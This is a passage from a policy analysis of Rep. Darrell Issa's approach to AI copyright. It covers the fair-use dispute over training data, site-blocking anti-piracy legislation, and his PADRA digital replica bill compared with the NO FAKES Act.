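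His "right to read" argument also doesn't address the main legal dispute. Reading a book doesn't infringe copyright because the reader makes no copy, but a developer copies the work to train a model. Even Damle, who thinks training is generally fair use, said in 2023 that photocopying library books to learn from them would infringe without a fair use defence. Scale may matter too, as Gooden himself pointed out at the 2023 hearing. When Callison-Burch compared a model to a teenager learning to sing from Taylor Swift's records, Gooden said he wasn't worried about a middle-school child taking over the music industry.

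On the question about output, Viswanathan said that copyright already covers exact copies and should not cover style, which artists have to be free to borrow. She said works that are close to the original without copying it are a harder case. Issa had wanted to hear from all five witnesses, but time ran out after her answer.

### Should Congress leave it to the courts?

The White House took a more definite position than Issa in its March 2026 framework. It considered training on copyrighted works lawful but wanted the courts to decide, and suggested that Congress might make collective licensing easier. This could help copyright owners bargain, since setting a price together can violate antitrust law. But a developer that expects to win on fair use has little reason to buy a licence. In September the Justice Department also made a filing in the copyright litigation against OpenAI.

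Damle presented the developers' argument for letting judges decide. Fair use has existed for almost two centuries, and courts have applied it to successive new technologies. They protected home video recording and the reuse of some software code, but not the music-sharing service Napster. He argued that judges can therefore distinguish a model that learns from songs from one that reproduces them. In his view, a collective licensing law would replace that flexibility with an assumption that all training infringes, and it would have to cover billions of works.

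Jeffrey Sedlik, a photographer, answered that stock agencies already sold licences for AI training, so unlicensed copying was destroying an existing market. Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, worried that judges would make policy if Congress was not clear enough. Lawsuits are also slow and expensive, which favours AI companies that have already copied the works.

Sedlik's evidence is good against the claim that licensing is impossible, but weaker against Damle's point about scale, since an agency can license its own catalogue but not the whole internet. The creators also disagreed about the remedy. Navarro didn't want Congress to impose a licence, and even Viswanathan favoured "a light hand" and hoped that private agreements would spread. Neither asked Congress to settle the whole question by statute. A disclosure law would help creators in court and in negotiations without deciding who is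 right, so Issa's retreat from the idea matters more than his silence on fair use.

He has not said whether the federal ingestion standards he called for in 2025 would require consent, payment or records.

### The bills he promised to move

Most of the June 2026 hearing was about older kinds of copying. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, an online service must promptly remove infringing material when the copyright owner notifies it, or lose its protection from liability. Issa said the law had "worked some". Services remove millions of listings a day, but he doubted that they were fast enough for live sport, where pirates have made their money by the end of the match. He said he had recently watched a cage fight at the White House while people around the world watched it for free.

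Issa attributed the loss of more than 230,000 jobs and $47.5 billion in GDP to video piracy. In a video he played, a film producer estimated losses of $29 billion to $71 billion and up to 560,000 jobs, so these numbers are rough. Issa also said that piracy money reached Hamas, Islamic State and the drug cartels, and that people had died as a result. Two witnesses described police raids on piracy networks that found drugs, weapons and cryptocurrency. That supports a link with organised crime, though neither mentioned the terrorist groups in his testimony that day.

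His main remedy is site blocking. A copyright owner would ask a federal court to find that a foreign site is dedicated to piracy, and the court could then order internet providers to block it. Supporters call this "no-fault" because the providers would not be accused of anything or owe damages. Chris Floyd of Amblin Entertainment, Steven Spielberg's company, said that nearly 60 countries had such a system and that traffic to pirate sites had fallen by 70% in Portugal and 25% in Australia. Issa had led a delegation to Britain and elsewhere to see how site blocking worked.

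Chris Mohr, whose trade association represents both publishers and technology platforms, said its members were split. Pirate sites often share servers with thousands of lawful ones, so a careless order can block the wrong site. He wanted a real judicial process, precise targeting, legal protection for providers that comply, and no single technical method imposed by the government. Zoe Lofgren, who helped defeat SOPA, an earlier anti-piracy bill, because of its risks to free expression, now has her own site-blocking bill. Her support for site blocking suggests the two sides have moved closer.

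Issa ended by pledging that the legislation would, "if I have my way, move under my watch". He said negotiators were circulating what he believed were final compromises, and that he would work with Jim Jordan to get it out of committee. Robertson (2026), in *Issa commits to US Judiciary votes on deepfake, anti-piracy legislation*, reported that Issa wanted the full committee to approve both the site-blocking and the deepfake bills before the term ended. Copyright Alliance's *Hearing Confirms Congress is Moving Ahead with Legislation to Protect Creators* called effective solutions "imminent", which was optimistic because the bills' wording was still under negotiation. Any bills that have not become law by the end of the term will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

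Site blocking would only slightly restrict training on copyrighted works. It could make it harder for an American developer to download books from a foreign pirate library, the conduct that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion. It would not affect copies that companies already hold or require them to pay for anything they collect from lawful sites.

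## How would his digital replica bill work

Issa's Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act, or PADRA, would make it easier for living people to sue over AI imitations of them that help sell something. It would not cover imitations made only to humiliate someone, and it would not protect the dead. The rival NO FAKES Act, a bipartisan bill, would cover both. It has gone further in Congress but raises harder questions about free speech.

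### What trademark law already covers

PADRA would amend section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute of 1946. The section mostly protects brands, but people can also use it to sue over false endorsement. A person has to prove that a company used their name, face, voice or something similar in connection with goods or services, and that this was likely to confuse buyers about whether the person was connected with the company or approved of its product.

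Confusion is usually the hardest part to prove. Courts consider how well the likely buyers know the person, how close the imitation is, whether the company meant to mislead and whether anyone was actually fooled. Plaintiffs often commission consumer surveys, which are expensive.

Issa protected his own trademarks in business and thinks the courts have neglected trademark law. According to Rev's transcript of the June 2026 hearing, he said at the end that confusion about source was once "all you really had to prove", and that he was shocked that courts had not applied that standard here. He said that if courts would not apply trademark law to likeness, Congress would have to give them "the authority and the mandate".

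He overstated the gap. Mohr (2026), in *Written Testimony of Christopher A. Mohr*, told the same hearing that section 43(a) already covers false endorsements that misuse a person's name, image or likeness. It can also cover voices. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for the singer Tom Waits, partly under section 43(a), over a Doritos radio ad with a sound-alike.

Many states go further by recognising a right of publicity, which lets people stop commercial uses of their identity even when nobody is confused. Mohr cited a 1983 case in which Johnny Carson, the television host, sued a company that sold "Here's Johnny" portable toilets. Carson's trademark claim failed because the court thought buyers were unlikely to believe he had endorsed the toilets, but he won on his right of publicity.

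### What would count as a replica

Issa introduced PADRA as H.R. 10550 on 20 December 2024, with Jay Obernolte and Ben Cline, a Virginia Republican on his subcommittee. U.S. Congress' *Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act* (2024) defines a digital replica as a computer-generated representation of an identifying characteristic of someone who is alive when the defendant uses it. It also has to meet three conditions:

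- Ordinary people in the relevant market would probably associate the characteristic with that person and nobody else.
- Those people would find the imitation identical to the real thing, or substantially indistinguishable from it.
- The imitation itself makes it apparent that its purpose, at least in part, was to duplicate the characteristic.

The "relevant market" is the market for the goods or services in the lawsuit. That definition would exclude most private people from protection. If a mattress company cloned an Ohio schoolteacher's voice for a national advertisement, few mattress buyers would connect the voice with her. She would have a better claim if a shop in her own town did it. Even a famous cellist might fail against a motor oil company, because few of its customers might recognize the cellist.

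The condition about purpose is oddly worded. A perfect clone sounds like a genuine recording, so a defendant could argue that nothing in it shows any duplication. A court would probably reject that argument, because accepting it would exempt the most convincing fakes.

The definition is broader in one respect than the one in NO FAKES, which covers only voice and visual likeness. The characteristic can be a person's image, voice or likeness, or "a characteristic of the creative works" of the person. An agency that used AI to imitate a living painter's recognizable brushwork in an advertisement might therefore be liable, although copyright does not protect style.

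### The presumption and what it costs

PADRA's main benefit for plaintiffs is a rebuttable presumption. Once they show that someone used a digital replica in connection with goods or services, the court would presume that the use is likely to confuse, and the defendant would have to produce evidence that it isn't. The plaintiff would still have to persuade the court, because the bill doesn't change the ordinary federal rules of evidence on that point. But many plaintiffs would no longer need a survey to show likely confusion at the outset.

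A company might rebut the presumption with a clear notice that the voice was artificial and the actor had not endorsed the product. Issa seems to have intended this. His office said in an announcement, reprinted in East County Magazine's *Rep. Issa Introduces Bill to Stop Misuse of AI-Generated Digital Replicas* (2024), that the presumption would encourage companies to take steps to prevent confusion.

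The bill exempts genuine news, public affairs and sports coverage, as well as commentary, criticism, satire, parody, scholarship and teaching. It also exempts creative works that are primarily expressive rather than commercial, and anything else the First Amendment protects. A film about a living politician could probably use a cloned voice even though the studio sells tickets. An advertisement for that film is a harder case because PADRA, unlike NO FAKES, has no specific exception for such advertisements.

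Plaintiffs who rely on the presumption would have to give up most other claims over the same use. They could still sue for copyright, patent or trademark infringement, or for trademark dilution, but not under any other "provision of Federal, State, local, or municipal law".

A plaintiff who relied on PADRA's presumption could give up the more valuable claim, as someone in Waits's position would have. The jury awarded Waits $100,000 under the Lanham Act, but about $2.4 million under California law for the misuse of his voice. The appeals court struck out the $100,000 because it duplicated the state award.

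Plaintiffs could avoid this by bringing an ordinary section 43(a) claim and proving confusion themselves. The wording also leaves some doubt about what they would lose. Publicity rights in some states and most defamation law come from court decisions, and a plaintiff could argue that these are not "provisions" of law. Issa insisted in 2025 that preemption should leave common-law claims alone, yet his own bill is unclear about them.

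PADRA would also prevent platforms from using section 230 of the Communications Act to defeat replica claims. Section 230 generally protects online services from lawsuits over what their users post, but not from intellectual property claims, and PADRA would classify section 43(a) as intellectual property law. The plaintiff would still have to show that the platform was itself responsible under trademark law, for example because it kept running an advertisement it knew to be fake.

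As drafted, the clause covers all of section 43(a), including false advertising claims unrelated to replicas. At least one federal appeals court has held that section 230 can protect companies from such claims. Issa may not have meant to change that.

### Two cases

Suppose a skincare company clones a famous living actor's voice for an online advertisement. Issa had this kind of case in mind, and his announcement mentioned fake endorsements by Tom Hanks, the country singer Lainey Wilson and Elon Musk. Skincare buyers would recognise the voice and could not tell it from the real one. The company used it to sell something, and no exception applies. The court would presume confusion, and the actor would win unless the company could rebut that presumption.

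The actor could ask a court to stop the advertisement and to award the company's profits and compensation for losses, which the court can increase. The company couldn't escape liability simply by saying that an agency had assured it the voice was licensed, because trademark infringement doesn't require intent. Under NO FAKES, by contrast, a company that isn't an online service would be liable only if it knew that the replica was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out.

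Suppose a student makes a video in which a 14-year-old classmate appears to confess to something shameful, and posts it for free. The classmate would have no claim under PADRA because the student did not use the video in connection with goods or services. Without a product, there is also no "relevant market" in which to judge whether people recognise her.

She might sue under state law for defamation or for intentionally causing emotional distress. If the video were sexual, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 would make publishing it a crime and require platforms to remove it after notice. If it were humiliating but not sexual, no federal law would clearly require its removal.

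Sean Astin, the actor who leads the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, gave almost the same example in June. When Hank Johnson asked him whether people who don't make a living from their likeness need protection, Astin said they needed it "as much, if not more".

### How NO FAKES differs

The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a property right in digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. The comparison below uses the Senate committee's amended text, from U.S. Congress' *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026).

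| | PADRA (H.R. 10550) | NO FAKES Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Living people whom buyers in the relevant market would recognise | Anyone, famous or not, and the heirs of the dead |
| Link to a sale | Required | Not required |
| After death | No protection | 10 years, then renewable for five years at a time while public use continues, up to 70 years |
| Takedown duties | None | Platforms must remove replicas after notice; those that mainly host user uploads must also block matching copies |
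| Money | Losses and the defendant's profits, with no fixed minimum | At least $5,000 per work from an individual and $25,000 from a company, with higher sums for some platforms |
| Disclaimers | May help to rebut confusion | No defence |
| State laws | Remain, but using the presumption costs a plaintiff most other claims | Laws from before 2 January 2025 remain, while the bill blocks many newer claims |

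The fixed sums would matter to the 14-year-old because her financial losses might be close to zero. Her parents could sue for her, and if the student had posted anonymously, they could get a subpoena to make the platform identify the account. She could also complain to the platform without going to court, and it would have to remove the video as soon as was technically and practically feasible.

PADRA and NO FAKES also differ clearly on protection after death. PADRA would not protect Johnny Cash, the subject of Issa's Los Angeles video, who died in 2003. Under NO FAKES, Cash's heirs could claim the right if they registered it in time and showed that they were still using his voice or likeness publicly. Continued sales of his recordings would count as public use.

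NO FAKES would also protect performers by limiting the contracts they could sign. They could not sell the right during their lifetime, and most licences could last no longer than ten years. PADRA has no provisions on licences.

The takedown system is the most contentious part. A person can request a video's removal with an electronic signature, but whoever posted it must respond with a handwritten signature witnessed in person by a notary, then wait at least 14 days. Even then, the platform can choose not to restore it. Mohr warned that services would remove lawful material to avoid damages. A platform that has made no good-faith effort to follow the rules would owe $5,000 for each copy or showing, up to $750,000 per work.

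A politician caught on a genuine but embarrassing video could claim it was fake to get it taken down. Under the bill, anyone who knowingly did this would owe damages of at least $25,000 per notice. A platform that had registered an agent to receive complaints and reasonably believed the video was real would be liable only for actual damages. These protections are useful, but someone has to be willing to go to court over the removal, and the election may be over by then.

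Neither bill would create a single national rule. NO FAKES would preempt state claims over replicas in expressive works, except those under older laws or laws on sexual or election-related replicas. Mohr complained that the exception for older laws would preserve Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which also makes distributors of some voice-cloning software liable.

PADRA is even further from a single national rule. Issa's office described it as a "nationwide minimum level of protection" that would preserve existing state laws. Yet in June 2026 he said that federal AI protection could not be "simply an additional law on top of hodgepodge laws", which is roughly what PADRA would be. Its ban on combining claims would reduce how many claims a company faces in some lawsuits, but the company would still have to follow just as many state laws.

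### Is the narrower route better?

The best argument for PADRA is constitutional. The First Amendment gives misleading commercial speech little or no protection, so a law limited to confusing uses in commerce is fairly safe. NO FAKES would also regulate videos that people share for free, including political ones, where constitutional protection is strongest, so its constitutionality depends much more on its exceptions. In *Digital Replicas and the First Amendment* (2024), Davis Wright Tremaine asked what counts as "bona fide" news and how "fleeting or negligible" a use has to be. Both phrases are still in the 2026 version of NO FAKES.

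PADRA also uses "bona fide", but a court's mistake about its meaning would usually affect an advertisement. *Rep. Darrell Issa proposes Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act (PADRA)* (2024), a post on the AI law blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, similarly favors a law for "one specific context" over a broad new right.

Issa also argues that courts already know how the Lanham Act works, including its rules on evidence, remedies and who is responsible for another person's infringement. This is true of the Act as a whole, but no court has applied PADRA's definition of a replica, and judges would have to work out what it means for a purpose to be "apparent" from an imitation.

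The bill's narrowness is also the main argument against it. PADRA would mostly strengthen a claim that famous people already have. It would do least for people with no other protection, and most victims of deepfakes would still have no remedy. Issa described the problem much more broadly. In his announcement he spoke of protecting "what belongs to each one of us", and at the June hearing he compared victims of deepfakes to a man who had asked where he could go to get his reputation back.

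PADRA seems a sensible but small improvement to advertising law. It would probably be most useful to well-known people in states with weak publicity rights. It leaves out too much to address deepfakes generally, and it may be better to keep the wider reach of NO FAKES and make wrongful takedowns easier to reverse.

Congress could also pass both bills, but then few plaintiffs would need PADRA. In the skincare case, the actor could sue under NO FAKES without having to prove confusion. To use PADRA's presumption, he would have to give up his NO FAKES claim, because it arises under another federal law. PADRA would still help people whose creative style a company had copied, and actors suing a company that honestly believed it had a licence.

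### Progress in Congress

Issa released a discussion draft of PADRA on 9 August 2024, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Rothman (2024), in *House Introduces Its Companion Version of NO FAKES Act*, called it "more targeted and narrower" than the House version of the NO FAKES Act, which was introduced that September. Issa introduced PADRA as H.R. 10550 with only two weeks left in the Congress, and it lapsed without a vote. In September 2025 he said PADRA would move forward.

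NO FAKES advanced first. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the 2026 version in the Senate in May with 15 cosponsors from both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June. According to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*, a few senators had First Amendment concerns but believed they could resolve them before a full Senate vote. The committee's amendments included a limit on liability for purely coincidental resemblances to people who are not well known.

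The bill's supporters include record companies, unions, broadcasters, the American Bar Association and the American Medical Association, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026) from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office.

Issa's view of NO FAKES is less clear. IPWatchdog's *House IP Subcommittee, Witnesses Urge Action on Site Blocking Mechanism, NO FAKES* (2026) quoted him as saying on 30 June that "NO FAKES is going to move under my watch". In Rev's transcript, he says "this legislation" rather than "NO FAKES", and his remarks about trademark law come moments later. Earlier in the hearing, he had asked Astin whether SAG-AFTRA would be "equally supportive" of other solutions that met the same goal. Astin answered that the union stood "four square" behind NO FAKES. Issa seems to have been willing to move some kind of replica bill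 while still hoping it would use trademark law.

His next bill supports that reading. On 3 August 2026 he introduced H.R. 10025, which has the same long title as H.R. 10550 and would also amend the Trademark Act. The shared title shows that he was still pursuing the trademark route, but he may have changed the details. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10025 (119th)* (2026) lists no activity after the bill's referral to the House Judiciary Committee.

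The House version of NO FAKES, H.R. 8915, was also still in committee on 12 August, according to IPO's *119th Congress — IP Legislation Overview* (2026). By early December the House Judiciary Committee had apparently not marked up either bill, and negotiators do not seem to have published a compromise.
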